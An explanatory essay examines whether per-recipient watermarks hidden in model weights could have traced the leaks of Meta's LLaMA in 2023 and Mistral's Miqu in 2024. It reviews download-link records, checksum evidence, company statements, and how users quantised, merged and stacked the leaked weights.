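# Whether per-recipient marking could have traced the LLaMA and Miqu weight leaks

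## What a marked copy is and what it can identify

LLaMA and Miqu are large language models whose files leaked onto the public internet. Meta built LLaMA and in early 2023 began sharing it with researchers who applied for access. According to a 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an unknown person with approved access posted it online within a week. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model by the French company Mistral under the name "Miqu". Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had received the model early.

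Engineers who hide identifiers in AI models now cite the LLaMA and Miqu leaks as examples of the problem they want to solve, as Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) do in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*. If every recipient gets a slightly different copy, a leaked copy can be traced to one of them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter compared this to the film industry's practice of marking the "screener" copies that critics receive before a release.

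### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

The leaked files were the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output for a given input. A model of LLaMA's size has billions of them. Software for running such models is easy to find, so anyone with the weights can run or alter the model on their own machines without asking the developer or going online.

Some companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model on the company's servers, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Gated release is a middle option in which the developer gives the weights only to people or organisations whose requests it has approved. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, has a setting for this. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, approval is automatic by default once a user agrees to share contact details, though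 the owner can review each request by hand instead. The owner can see all accepted users and withdraw anyone's access at any time.

The basic weakness of gated release is that withdrawing access stops future downloads but has no effect on copies users already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that once weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites can delete the copies they hold, for example after a takedown notice, which is a request to remove material because it infringes the sender's rights. Deletion puts off casual users, but determined ones can look for a copy that somebody else kept or re-hosted. LLaMA's weights spread over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so the copies did not depend on any one company's server.

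Leaked weights also rarely stay in their original form. The most common change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, making the model smaller but slightly less precise. *llama-dl*, a download script that Shawn Presser (shawwn) published in March 2023, lists eight files of about 16.3 gigabytes each for the largest version of LLaMA, which has 65 billion weights. That is roughly 131 gigabytes, or 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up about 33 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop machine can hold.

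People also fine-tune leaked models by training them further on new material, and merge them with other models by averaging the weights or stacking the layers. A model made from leaked weights by converting, fine-tuning or merging them is a derivative model. A developer trying to trace a leak may therefore find a copy that is several steps removed from the one it handed over.

### Three places where a recipient's identity can sit

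A developer can record a copy's recipient in the delivery channel, in the small files distributed with the weights, or in the weights themselves. These records differ a lot in who can read them and how easily a leaker can remove them.

The oldest and cheapest option is to track the delivery channel. An applicant fills in a form, the developer approves it, and a server logs the download. For LLaMA, Meta emailed each approved applicant a unique download link. Meta kept this method for later models, with tighter limits. Meta's *Getting the models* describes a link that expires after 24 hours or five downloads. Only the developer or the hosting site can read these records, and a leaker cannot erase them because they are on someone else's server. But the records can't link a leaked copy to a particular download. If five hundred people downloaded identical files, all five hundred are suspects,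 though the date of the leak may rule out a few. The log also relies on the details applicants enter in the form, so a person who gave a false name appears under that name.

Files that accompany the weights can carry the same information, usually by accident. Meta's download script for LLaMA began with an empty line where each recipient pasted their personal link. The script then fetched the weights and a few small text files, such as one of settings and one of checksums (short codes, computed from a file's contents, that change if the file does). Anyone who passed on the completed script with the weights also passed on their link. According to shawwn, the LLaMA torrent contained the leaker's own link, which still worked. Anyone can read this kind of identifier by opening a text file, but only the developer can match the link to an applicant. It is also the easiest kind to lose, since deleting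 one line or uploading only the weights removes it. It is easy to fake as well, because a person who has seen someone else's link can paste it into their own copy of the script.

Marks in the weights avoid most of these problems because they are part of what people want to copy, so they survive renaming the file or stripping everything around it. Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, presented what they described as the first method for giving each user's copy of a neural network its own code, about five years before LLaMA leaked. Normally, only someone with the developer's secret information can read the mark, and a leaker may not know that it is there. But marked copies have different checksums, so two recipients who compare checksums will discover that their copies differ.

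Changing a model's weights can erase a mark hidden in them. Suppose a developer encodes part of a mark by changing one weight from 0.4137 to 0.4147. Quantisation to 4 bits leaves only sixteen possible values, and if those are evenly spaced between −1 and 1, both numbers round to 0.47 and the difference is lost. To avoid this, a developer can spread the mark over many weights or put it in something that rounding mostly leaves alone, such as the order in which a layer's units appear in the file. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) used the second method in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*. They also acknowledged that a recipient who knows the method can remove the mark without degrading the model, in which case the developer learns only that the copy is unauthorised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making such marks resistant to modification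 as an open problem.

### Ownership marks and per-recipient marks

A per-recipient mark hidden in a model's weights differs in each recipient's copy, so a leaked copy can be traced to one recipient. An ownership mark is the same in every copy, so it shows only whose model it is.

A developer might give a model to a university lab, a bank and a software firm, with the same two-digit pattern, 01, hidden in all three copies. If the model later appears on a public site, the developer can read 01 in the file and prove that the model is its own, which may help with a takedown notice. But the pattern doesn't make any of the three recipients more or less likely to be the source. *FedTracker* (2022), a paper on models that several organisations train together, also notes that identical copies give no way to tell the participants apart.

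Now suppose the lab's copy carries 01, the bank's 10 and the firm's 11. If the developer reads 10 in the leaked copy, it can check its records and trace the copy to the bank. The mark also proves ownership, because only this developer hands out copies with such patterns. If quantisation has damaged the second digit, the developer can read only the 1, which narrows the suspects from three to two, the bank and the firm. If the developer had given the model only to the bank, the plain ownership mark would have identified the source just as well, provided nobody had taken a copy from the developer itself.

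A long recipient list is not much of an obstacle. Each added binary digit doubles the number of distinct copies, and *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) embeds 28 digits, enough for more than 268 million copies. Recipients who cooperate are harder to deal with. If two of them average their weights, they blur the places where their copies differ, which is where the marks are. Chen and colleagues therefore list resistance to this kind of collusion among the things a per-recipient mark needs and an ownership mark does not. They also ask that the chance of accusing an innocent user be very low. That requirement deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a false match here implicates a customer or researcher who did nothing, whereas a false match in an ownership dispute embarrasses the developer.

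Researchers use the terms for these marks inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "fingerprint" for a code that differs from user to user. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any signature that ties a model to its source, including signatures that arise in training without anyone planting them. "Watermark" can mean either kind of mark in the weights, or a statistical pattern in the text a model generates. The developer's software often adds that pattern during generation, in which case it disappears when someone runs the weights with different software. So when Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the leaked Miqu file as watermarked, readers could not tell from that word alone whether the mark could identify anyone.

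### Reading a mark, and who it points to

A developer can read a mark in two ways. In white-box reading, the developer extracts the mark directly from the weight file. Some methods also require the original, unmarked weights for comparison, which only the developer should have. In black-box reading, the developer can only query a running model, such as one inside a company's product. The developer sends it secret trigger phrases that no ordinary user would type and reads the mark from the model's responses.

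Black-box reading is more convenient but usually gives weaker evidence, because whoever runs the model can filter odd-looking requests or change how the model picks its words. *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) treats black-box and white-box reading as stages of one investigation. The model's answers identify at least one guilty party, which justifies a demand for the full weights, and the weights then provide stronger evidence and any remaining names. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer might obtain the weights through a court order or by buying them on the grey market. Meta and Mistral needed neither, because both leaks made the file itself public. They could have used white-box reading from the first day, and any black-box method would have been only a backup.

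If a mark is read perfectly, the result is attribution, which means linking a leaked copy to the recipient it was issued to. That recipient may not be the person who leaked it. Fernandez and colleagues describe a provider, Alice, who wants to trace a leaked model to a user, Bob, who can be an individual or an organisation. When Bob is an organisation, the mark would not identify which person inside it leaked the model. By Mistral's account, Miqu was leaked by an employee of a customer that had received the model. Identifying such an employee takes the customer's own records of who opened or copied the file, which the customer may not have kept or may not want to share.

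Tracing a leak to an individual is not much simpler, because an approved researcher might put the files on a shared university server or lose control of an email account. Liu and colleagues assume that an adversary may illicitly obtain a licensee's copy, for instance by taking apart a product that contains the model, and in that case the mark identifies the victim of the theft. A developer could issue a separately marked copy to every employee of a customer, but the customer would have to keep those copies apart, and most organisations would rather put one copy on one server. A per-recipient mark is best understood as a reason to question a particular recipient.

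*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a 2026 paper on how attackers might smuggle weights out, gives the usual reasons for tracing a stolen model. The company can spot the model in use, work out when and where the theft happened so it can tighten security, and pursue legal remedies. These steps all come after the theft and don't recover the weights. The value of a mark in a real leak therefore depends on what the company could already work out without one, and on what it was able and willing to do once it knew whose copy had leaked.

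Meta and Mistral already had clues to the source of their leaks. The LLaMA torrent contained a download link that Meta had issued to one applicant, and Mistral knew enough to blame an employee of an early-access customer. What more would a per-recipient mark have told either company? If it had supplied a missing name, would that have changed how far the weights spread, deterred later recipients from leaking, or altered what lawmakers did?

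## First-hand accounts of the LLaMA leak

### The release

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in a blog post, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights, and Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked the computing resources to study large models. The licence allowed only noncommercial use and focused on research. Meta would grant access case by case to academic researchers, people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations, and industry research laboratories. It said these terms were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The post did not mention hidden marks or any other way of tracing a copy.

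People applied for access through a Google Form that Meta linked from the LLaMA paper. Approved applicants received a download link by email and ran Meta's script with it. The script checked the downloaded files against checksums from the same server.

Many applicants never got access. Some, including industry researchers, complained that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason, according to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*. On 1 March, people on LLaMA's GitHub page were still asking whether anyone had been given access. Approved applicants first posted there about download problems early on 2 March (UTC). If those posts roughly indicate when Meta sent its emails, the leak followed within about a day, when few people would have had the files.

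### The torrent

The model first appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* (Analytics India Magazine) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on the site's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time on a Thursday, which was 16:15 UTC on 2 March. *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (The Verge) dates the post to 3 March.

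The earlier date fits better with the timing of a proposed change to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The proposal, titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", put the torrent alongside Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process. GitHub recorded the proposal at 23:05 UTC on 2 March, so the torrent was almost certainly public by then.

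The fullest description of the files comes from Shawn Presser (shawwn online), an independent AI researcher who helped to spread the model. He listed 25 files totalling 235,164,838,073 bytes, or 235 gigabytes (219 in binary units). Fifteen files hold weights, including a single 13.5-gigabyte file for the smallest model. The other ten are small files containing settings, checksum lists, and the vocabulary that the model uses to split text into pieces. The files label the 33-billion-parameter model "30B".

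Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the 7B and 65B models, which may be a misreading of "7B to 65B". Users soon also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### The working download link

Presser answered questions from The Verge on 6 March and posted the whole exchange online under his username, shawwn (2023). The reporter asked whether Meta could trace the leak, but the published article left out his answer. His transcript and the notes he kept that weekend are therefore the main record of the download link.

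Presser started downloading the 4chan torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found Meta's download script with someone's personal link still in it. The link worked, and he downloaded the files straight from Meta at up to 220 megabytes per second, compared with about 11 for the torrent. The full set took 19 minutes. He concluded that the leaker had included the link by accident.

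He then announced his find on Twitter and published *llama-dl*, a script with the link built in. Anyone could download all four models from Meta with one command, using the access Meta had granted the leaker. Presser acknowledged that knowingly using a link intended for someone else might be illegal, but he thought Meta was unlikely to go after people for it because that would hurt its reputation among AI researchers.

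Meta closed the link within about two hours. shawwn logged the closure at 2:43 am in Chicago. By then he had his own copy, and he moved it to Cloudflare's R2, a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Other services charge by the gigabyte, which makes it expensive to give away a model this large. At 3:58 am, 75 minutes after the closure, he changed his script to download from the new copy. (In the interview he put the gap at 90 minutes.) Downloads were slower than from Meta but still took less than two hours. By 6 March more than 140,000 people had seen his announcement, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the model.

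Presser's log gives the hour when Meta closed the link but not the day. The log includes a torrent speed that he measured on 4 March, and shawwn added an update to a later version on the morning of 5 March, so Meta must have closed the link in the early hours of one of those days. Either way, the link worked for more than a day after the torrent came out. Under the 24-hour limit that Meta set for later models, it would have expired before Presser found it.

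The delay also suggests that Meta was not looking closely. Anyone at the company could have opened the torrent on 2 or 3 March and read the link in the script, as Presser did. Either nobody did, or nobody acted on the link until a stranger started advertising it to the public.

### From the link to a person

Presser (shawwn) thought that Meta could find the leaker. He imagined that someone would apply, Meta would agree, and an employee would use an internal page to generate a link for that person. Meta would then have a list of every link it had sent out and could search it for the one in the torrent. Presser said he would be "shocked" if Meta had not done so.

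He had no inside knowledge of Meta's systems and said only that the process "probably" worked this way. But his conclusion holds even if he was wrong about the details, because Meta sent the links by email and needed only a record of its outgoing messages to match a link to an address. Meta very likely kept such a record, since it decided on applications one at a time.

The link's closure confirms that the link was real and that Meta controlled it, but it doesn't show that Meta identified the recipient. Meta could have copied the link from Presser's public script and blocked it without checking whose it was, or it could have cancelled a batch of links at once.

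The Verge also asked Presser about speculation that a Meta employee was behind the leak. He doubted it, since Meta was sending links to outside researchers and one of them could easily have passed the files on. The personal link in the torrent fits that explanation but doesn't rule out an employee, who could have applied through the form or obtained an applicant's email.

A match would have given Meta only the details on one application form, which might not have been the leaker's. Presser's belief that the leaker included the link by accident is also an inference, though the most natural one, because a person sharing a whole folder can easily forget what is in the script. However, a leaker who applied under a false name would have had little reason to remove the link, and a planted link would look the same.

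### The reported "identifier code"

Analytics India Magazine gave a different account. It reported that the leaker had mistakenly included a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model, and that Meta had built this code specifically to catch leakers. The magazine gave no source. A reader could easily take this to mean that Meta had hidden a per-recipient mark in LLaMA's weights. On 3 March, a commenter on LLaMA's GitHub page had already wondered whether Meta had embedded secret code words in the weights to identify leakers.

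The evidence supports Presser's account. He said which file held the identifier and what it did, and he published it in a form that other people could test. Meta then disabled it. The magazine's reference to a mistake by the leaker also fits a download link better than a hidden mark, because a leaker can carelessly include a link, but nobody can share the weights without a mark that is embedded in them. Most likely the magazine had heard about the link and described it loosely.

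Meta did not say in any of its statements that month whether it had designed the links to catch leakers. The obvious purpose of a personal link is to let approved people in and keep everyone else out, but it can also help with tracing even if nobody planned it that way.

The magazine also wrote that Meta seemed to have taken no action, citing the torrent's continued availability. Meta had closed the link, the only source it controlled, but could not shut down the torrent.

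### Whether recipients got different weights

The best way to test whether the weights also carried a per-recipient mark is to compare checksums from two people who each received LLaMA directly from Meta. If the checksums match, the files contain no per-recipient mark, not even one that only Meta could read. This test would not detect an ownership mark, which would be the same in every copy.

Presser ran a comparison that resembles this test but falls short of it. He downloaded the models through the leaked link, then opened the torrent in the same folder. BitTorrent software checks the files on disk against hashes stored in the torrent and fetches any part that is missing or different. Presser's software began sharing the files immediately, so it had found nothing to replace. He reasonably took this as proof that his script was safe to use.

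But the torrent presumably came from the leaker's link, and so did Presser's download. If Meta had marked each applicant's copy, both would have carried the same mark and matched. They would also have matched if Meta had sent everyone identical files, so the match doesn't show whether Meta marked the copies.

Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official model that Meta distributed, and that they matched. If he held an official copy and compared checksums, the match would rule out a per-recipient mark in the files he checked. But the article doesn't describe his method. He might have compared only file sizes or the text the two models produced, and a marked copy could pass either check.

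The broadest evidence comes from llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. On 23 March, *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"* (Walter and Rusnak, 2023) restored a list of 20 checksums to the project, covering all 15 weight files along with the settings and vocabulary. The project's instructions asked users to check their files against this list before reporting a problem. Everyone used the same list, with no suggestion that one person's official copy might differ from another's. The maintainers removed the entries for converted files until someone could verify them.

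If Meta had marked each copy, every approved researcher who followed these instructions would have seen one mismatch per marked file, perhaps 15 in all, and would probably have noticed the pattern.

Walter and Rusnak did not say whose files they had used to make the list. The same instructions directed people who still needed the model to the GitHub proposal containing the torrent link, so many llama.cpp users probably had the leaked copy. Their files would have matched a list made from that copy whether or not Meta had marked anything. The list is evidence about marking only if approved researchers also used the program and checked their files. Some probably did, since it was an easy way to run a model they had permission to use, but the list alone doesn't prove it.

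Meta's checksum lists are another reason to doubt that the weights differed between recipients. The server supplied a list with each model so that applicants could check that their downloads were intact. If Meta had changed the weights for each person, it would also have had to produce matching lists, or the check would have failed. That is possible, but it would have been a lot of work for a programme that handled applications through a Google Form.

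One of these lists, for the smallest model, is public on Hugging Face, where TheStoneMX posted it in *llama-7b*. It is 100 bytes long, the same as the one in the torrent. This doesn't show that the two lists match, because all the checksums have the same length and any list covering the same two file names would also be 100 bytes. Only the checksums themselves could show a difference, and it isn't clear where TheStoneMX got the copy.

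Meta very probably sent the same weights to every applicant. Di Ferrante's comparison and the llama.cpp list support this for separate reasons, and nothing from Meta contradicts it. Any researcher who still has the files from an approved download could settle the question by comparing their checksums with the llama.cpp list.

### Meta's response

Meta commented on the leak within days. It gave its fullest statement to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, which published it in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. A spokesperson said that Meta aimed to share advanced models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them, and that it had released LLaMA the same way as earlier models. The spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said Meta still believed its approach struck the right balance between responsibility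 and openness.

Meta's remark did not deny the leak, but it did not quite confirm it either, since people can try to get around a process without succeeding. The Verge attributed the same remark to Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, and reported that the company refused to say whether the leaked files were authentic or where they had come from. Guzman (2023) reports in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that Meta also said it would not end its open research practices.

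Meta had closed the leaked link and was already sending takedown notices to sites that hosted the weights.

In these March 2023 statements, Meta did not name a recipient or say whether it had looked up the link in the torrent or withdrawn anyone's access. Presser's account shows that Meta could have connected the link to an application, but whether it did is unknown. It may never have checked, or it may have found an application with false details. It may also have identified a researcher and dealt with the matter privately, perhaps through the person's university or employer.

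## First-hand accounts of the Miqu leak

### From upload to confirmation

The Miqu leak began with an unexplained upload to Hugging Face. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files "on or about January 28" 2024. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to them on 4chan the same day.

Miqudev probably uploaded the model two days before the date VentureBeat gives, which may be when people started to notice it. The change log of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* starts on 26 January, when miqudev added the first weight file. In a blog post from about 1 February, the software company Second State (2024) also dated the upload to six days earlier.

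miqudev posted three versions, all in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses. They take up 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. Miqu has 69 billion weights, so the files store roughly 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. A 16-bit copy would take up about 138 gigabytes, and miqudev never posted one. In *Create README.md*, the change that added a description page, miqudev called Miqu the "first model in the potential series" and recommended some settings. The page did not say who had trained the model, but it told users to format their prompts the way Mistral's models expect.

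The name was another strong hint that Miqu came from Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized". The model also did very well on public tests. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company had released its Mixtral model through a torrent shortly before.

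Nexesenex (2024), another user who examined the files, noted in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* that Miqu could take in about 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, far more than Llama 2, the Meta model it otherwise resembled. One of Miqu's internal settings matched only Meta's CodeLlama models, but it scored much better than the CodeLlama model of the same size. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 1.0* (2023) gives the same 32,000-token limit for the company's commercial model of that period.

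Arthur Mensch confirmed the leak on X at 16:55 UTC on 31 January, five days after the upload. The time comes from the number in the post's address, which X generates from the time of posting. A Hugging Face user quoted the address in *Ethical issue(s)*, a request to remove the model.

### What Mensch disclosed

Mensch blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early-access customers. He said the leaked copy was "quantised (and watermarked)" and came from an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, he said, because it wanted to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". The main training finished in late September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

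Retraining from Llama 2 means that Mistral started with Meta's published weights and continued training them on a large amount of text. Anyone can download Llama 2 and subtract its weights from Miqu's, but most of the difference would come from Mistral's training, which would hide a small change made as a mark.

Mensch confirmed only that the model was Mistral's and that it was old. He did not mention Mistral Medium, although a Smol AI newsletter item was titled *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*. The inference is reasonable, since the two models share a 32,000-token limit and Miqu scored just below Mistral Medium on at least one test.

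Mensch's two descriptions of how Mistral shared the model are hard to reconcile. "A few selected customers" suggests a short list, while "quite openly" suggests that Mistral did not guard the files closely. Both could be true if a handful of customers received the files with few restrictions. Mensch did not give the number of customers, which matters a great deal for tracing.

Everything known about the leaker comes from Mensch's post. He had a reason to blame someone outside the company, because people were accusing Mistral itself of leaking the model. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder named the customer or quoted anyone from it. His account is plausible, and admitting that a customer leaked a model is unflattering for a company that sells models to businesses, but no independent source has corroborated it.

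Mensch's only other known response was a joke. He used Hugging Face's system for suggesting edits to propose a change titled "Might consider attribution" to miqudev's description page. miqudev accepted the edit, and miqudev's files show that the page grew from about 0.5 to 8.5 kilobytes. Mensch did not ask for the model's removal.

### What Mistral has kept private

Mensch did not say in his post what kind of watermark the copy carried, whether the watermark differed between customers, whether it led Mistral to the leaker, or what happened to the employee.

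The watermark was more likely in the weights, either as a pattern in the numbers or as a trained response to a trigger phrase. A pattern that software adds to generated text would not have helped, because users ran Miqu with their own software. Mistral could also have added a serial number to the list of named settings at the start of the GGUF file, but anyone could delete it, and converting the file to another format might drop it by accident.

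It is harder to guess whether the mark differed by customer. Mensch did not say how Mistral found the leaker, though readers could easily infer that the watermark identified the employee, because he mentioned the employee and the watermarked copy in the same sentence. His post would fit an ownership mark equally well, or a per-recipient mark that Mistral never had to read because it had already found the source another way.

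Mensch also did not say whether the employee had lost their job, faced a legal claim or received only a warning. On 4 February, four days after his post, the miqudev account replied to a joke by desuAnon in *desu*, a discussion thread on the model's page, and then closed the thread. If the employee ran the account, they were still joking with users after Mensch had publicly described them. They may not have been in much trouble, or Mistral may have known which customer they worked for but not who they were. The employee may also have passed the files to someone else, who ran the account.

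### How Mistral could have known

Even a per-recipient mark would have identified only the customer. Mensch may have assumed that an employee was responsible, which is the obvious guess when a company's copy leaks, or someone may have told him.

Mistral may have traced the leak using a short customer list. If it had given the model to five companies, it could have called them all in an afternoon, so five days was plenty of time. This explanation needs no technology and fits the phrase "a few selected customers", but it fits "quite openly" less well. A list with more than one name would also only narrow the search, not identify the source by itself.

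Mistral may have compressed the model into GGUF files for a customer that wanted to run it on modest hardware. If nobody else had received that format, it alone would have identified the customer. The leaked files are weak evidence that this happened, because anyone with 16-bit weights can make GGUF files using llama.cpp's free tools. Nexesenex thought that miqudev's smallest file had most probably come from a 16-bit original. If so, either Mistral made the compressed files itself or the leaker had the full weights and posted smaller versions, which are easier to share. In the second case, the format would not identify the customer.

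Nexesenex did not explain the guess, though the page compares miqudev's smallest file with a version of similar size that Nexesenex made from miqudev's largest file. The remade version predicted text slightly better, but Nexesenex had also used a more careful rounding method, so the comparison cannot show what miqudev started from.

Mistral presumably knew which customers had received this version of the model and when, so it could have ruled out those who had received only later models. Its delivery dates would have been less useful than Meta's, because LLaMA leaked within about a day of the first downloads, while a Mistral customer could have held its copy for up to four months.

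The employee may have admitted to the leak, or told colleagues who then reported it. This would explain why Mensch described the employee's motive as well as their job, since "over-enthusiastic" sounds like a judgement about someone whose reasons he knew. It could also have been a polite way to avoid embarrassing a customer.

The customer would have had good reason to check its records once the model became famous, especially if it had signed a confidentiality agreement.

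If each customer's copy carried its own watermark and Mistral could still read it in the compressed files, Mistral could have identified the customer without anyone's cooperation, then asked that customer to find the employee. This is the only explanation in which per-recipient marking identified the customer, and it is compatible with Mensch's post.

These explanations can overlap. A mark might have pointed to a customer whose managers then found the employee, or an employee might have confessed before anyone at Mistral opened the file. In the simplest account, Mistral had a short list of customers and talked to one of them. This explains everything Mensch said about the leaker without assuming a watermark, but it isn't evidence that Mistral didn't use one.

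Mensch could also have mentioned the watermark to warn other customers, and the warning would have worked the same way whether or not the mark had helped trace the leak.

### What users did to the files

Users altered Miqu mostly to make it easier to run or better at writing fiction, and were not trying to erase a watermark. But each change altered what a developer would find in the file, so the changes are a realistic list of what a watermark would have had to survive.

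The first alteration to the model was compression, which happened before the public saw it. llama.cpp's compressed formats divide the weights into small blocks, store a scale for each block, and round every weight to one of a few levels on that scale. Even miqudev's largest file lacks most of the fine detail of a 16-bit original.

Most tools for training and merging models cannot work directly with GGUF files, so users converted the largest file back to 16-bit numbers. alpindale had published a converted version, *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, by 28 January. 152334H followed with *miqu-1-70b-sf* on 30 January, according to its page on Featherless, a commercial model-hosting service. Labonne's description of 152334H's version as unquantised was misleading, because conversion stores each rounded number in 16 bits but cannot recover the digits that rounding removed.

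The conversion also rearranged the weights, because the two formats store some tables of weights in different orders. 152334H said that the new version had these tables "rotated less wrongly" than alpindale's. A developer looking for a mark at particular positions would first have to put the tables back in their original order.

152334H tested the conversion by giving it and the leaked file the same request for comic prose. Both answers began with the same 22 words, then diverged in the middle of the first sentence. 152334H did not say why. Small numerical differences between two programs can change one word, which then affects the rest of the text.

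Most later models derive from this version. Hugging Face lists 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges, 14 quantisations and 13 adapters (small files of adjustments added to a model) made from it. 152334H had added a licence that forbids merging without permission.

Users were already training Miqu further by the time Mensch confirmed the leak. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates one fine-tuned version to the same day, 31 January, and describes it as a quick experiment. Another fine-tuned version, Senku, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, against 84.5 for Miqu.

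Senku's maker published the adjustments separately as well as combined with Miqu's weights. The usual way to produce adjustments like these is low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of weights W directly, the trainer learns two much thinner tables, A and B, and adds their product to the original:

W′ = W + BA

Nearly every number in the table changes, but usually by a small amount and in a limited number of directions. Most of the original pattern in W remains.

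Midnight-Miqu is a blend of 152334H's version of Miqu and Midnight-Rose, a story-writing model. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024) dates the blend to 29 February. Its maker, sophosympatheia, used SLERP, which treats each table of weights as an arrow and picks a point on the arc between the two models' arrows. When the arrows are close together, this is almost the same as a weighted average. If a weight is 0.40 in Miqu and 0.44 in the other model, an equal blend gives about 0.42.

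If a mark had raised that weight in Miqu by 0.001, an equal blend would have left only half of the increase, and the other model's values would have added noise. But according to PromptLayer's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0*, the merge kept Miqu's first and last layers and mixed only those in between, so a mark in the outer layers would not have been averaged.

Users then used the merged model in further merges. Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* describes a second version that merges the first with Tess-70B, using 152334H's Miqu as the base. The method, DARE, takes the differences between each model and the base, discards a random share of them, enlarges the rest to compensate, and adds them to the base. Because the base was Miqu, the result kept its weights more or less whole, with the other models' changes added at scattered positions.

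Some users made bigger models by interleaving layers. In *miquliz-120b-GGUF*, wolfram published the recipe for a 137-layer model built from Miqu and another model, lzlv. It takes a run of layers from Miqu, then an overlapping run from lzlv, and so on. By that recipe, 76 of the 137 layers come from Miqu, which has 80, and the four missing layers fall in the gaps between runs.

Stacking leaves the weights inside each layer unchanged but moves the layers. Miqu's layer 17, for instance, becomes layer 32 in the new model (counting from zero). A developer looking for part of a mark in layer 17 would find another model's weights there, and would have to compare layers to locate Miqu's. Any part of a mark in a dropped layer would be lost.

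wolfram also stacked Miqu on itself. The recipe in wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF* uses layers 0 to 39, then 20 to 59, then 40 to 79. The result has 120 layers, and half of Miqu's layers appear twice. In this case a developer would find two copies of some parts of the mark.

Because few people can run a 16-bit model of this size at home, users usually compressed the finished models before sharing them. wolfram's stacked models came in versions of about 2.4 to 5 bits per weight. Nexesenex compressed Miqu itself much further, converting the largest leaked file to 8 bits and then to less than 2. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, one of these tiny versions scored 78.1 per cent, against 86.5 for miqudev's smallest file. It was clearly worse but still usable, so a mark that could not survive this much compression would have been lost from a model that people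 might run.

A downloaded copy of miquliz had therefore gone through compression, conversion to 16 bits, stacking and a second compression. Part of its history was still easy to trace because wolfram credited Mistral for the original model, miqudev for the leaked files and 152334H for the 16-bit version. The credits did not identify the customer that had received the files from Mistral.

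## Experiments on marks hidden in model weights

Whether a customer's mark could still be read from a file like miquliz depends on how the developer hid it. Since the LLaMA leak, researchers have published several ways to hide a recipient's identity in a large model and have tested them against compression, further training and collusion. The mark survived most of those tests, but the methods' inventors ran nearly all of them, mostly on models much smaller than Miqu, and usually applied one change at a time.

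### Marking a model by reordering it

Fernandez and colleagues, at Meta's AI research laboratory and the French computing research institute Inria, published a marking method in October 2023, seven months after LLaMA leaked and before Miqu did. They tested it on LLaMA models. Earlier methods hid a mark by training the model a little further for each recipient, and the largest language model in the earlier work they reviewed had about 300 million weights. The largest LLaMA has more than two hundred times as many, so further training a copy for each applicant would have been very expensive.

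The 2023 scheme needs no training because many files can describe the same model. A layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, each of which computes a number from the layer's input and adds its contribution to a total. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, a developer can shuffle the units without changing the model's answers, as long as each unit's weights move together in every table where they appear. The developer can also shuffle attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which earlier words matter for the next one, in the same way.

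Fernandez and colleagues also used two other changes that leave the answers alone. One is rescaling: if the developer doubles a number at one step and halves the weights that multiply it at the next, the product is the same. The other affects the two tables, W_Q and W_K, that an attention head uses to compare words. The head only ever uses the product of the two, so the developer can multiply one by a matrix P and the other by a matching inverse:

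(W_Q P)(W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q P P⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

LLaMA's way of tracking word positions limits P to rotating and rescaling pairs of numbers, but that still leaves plenty of choices.

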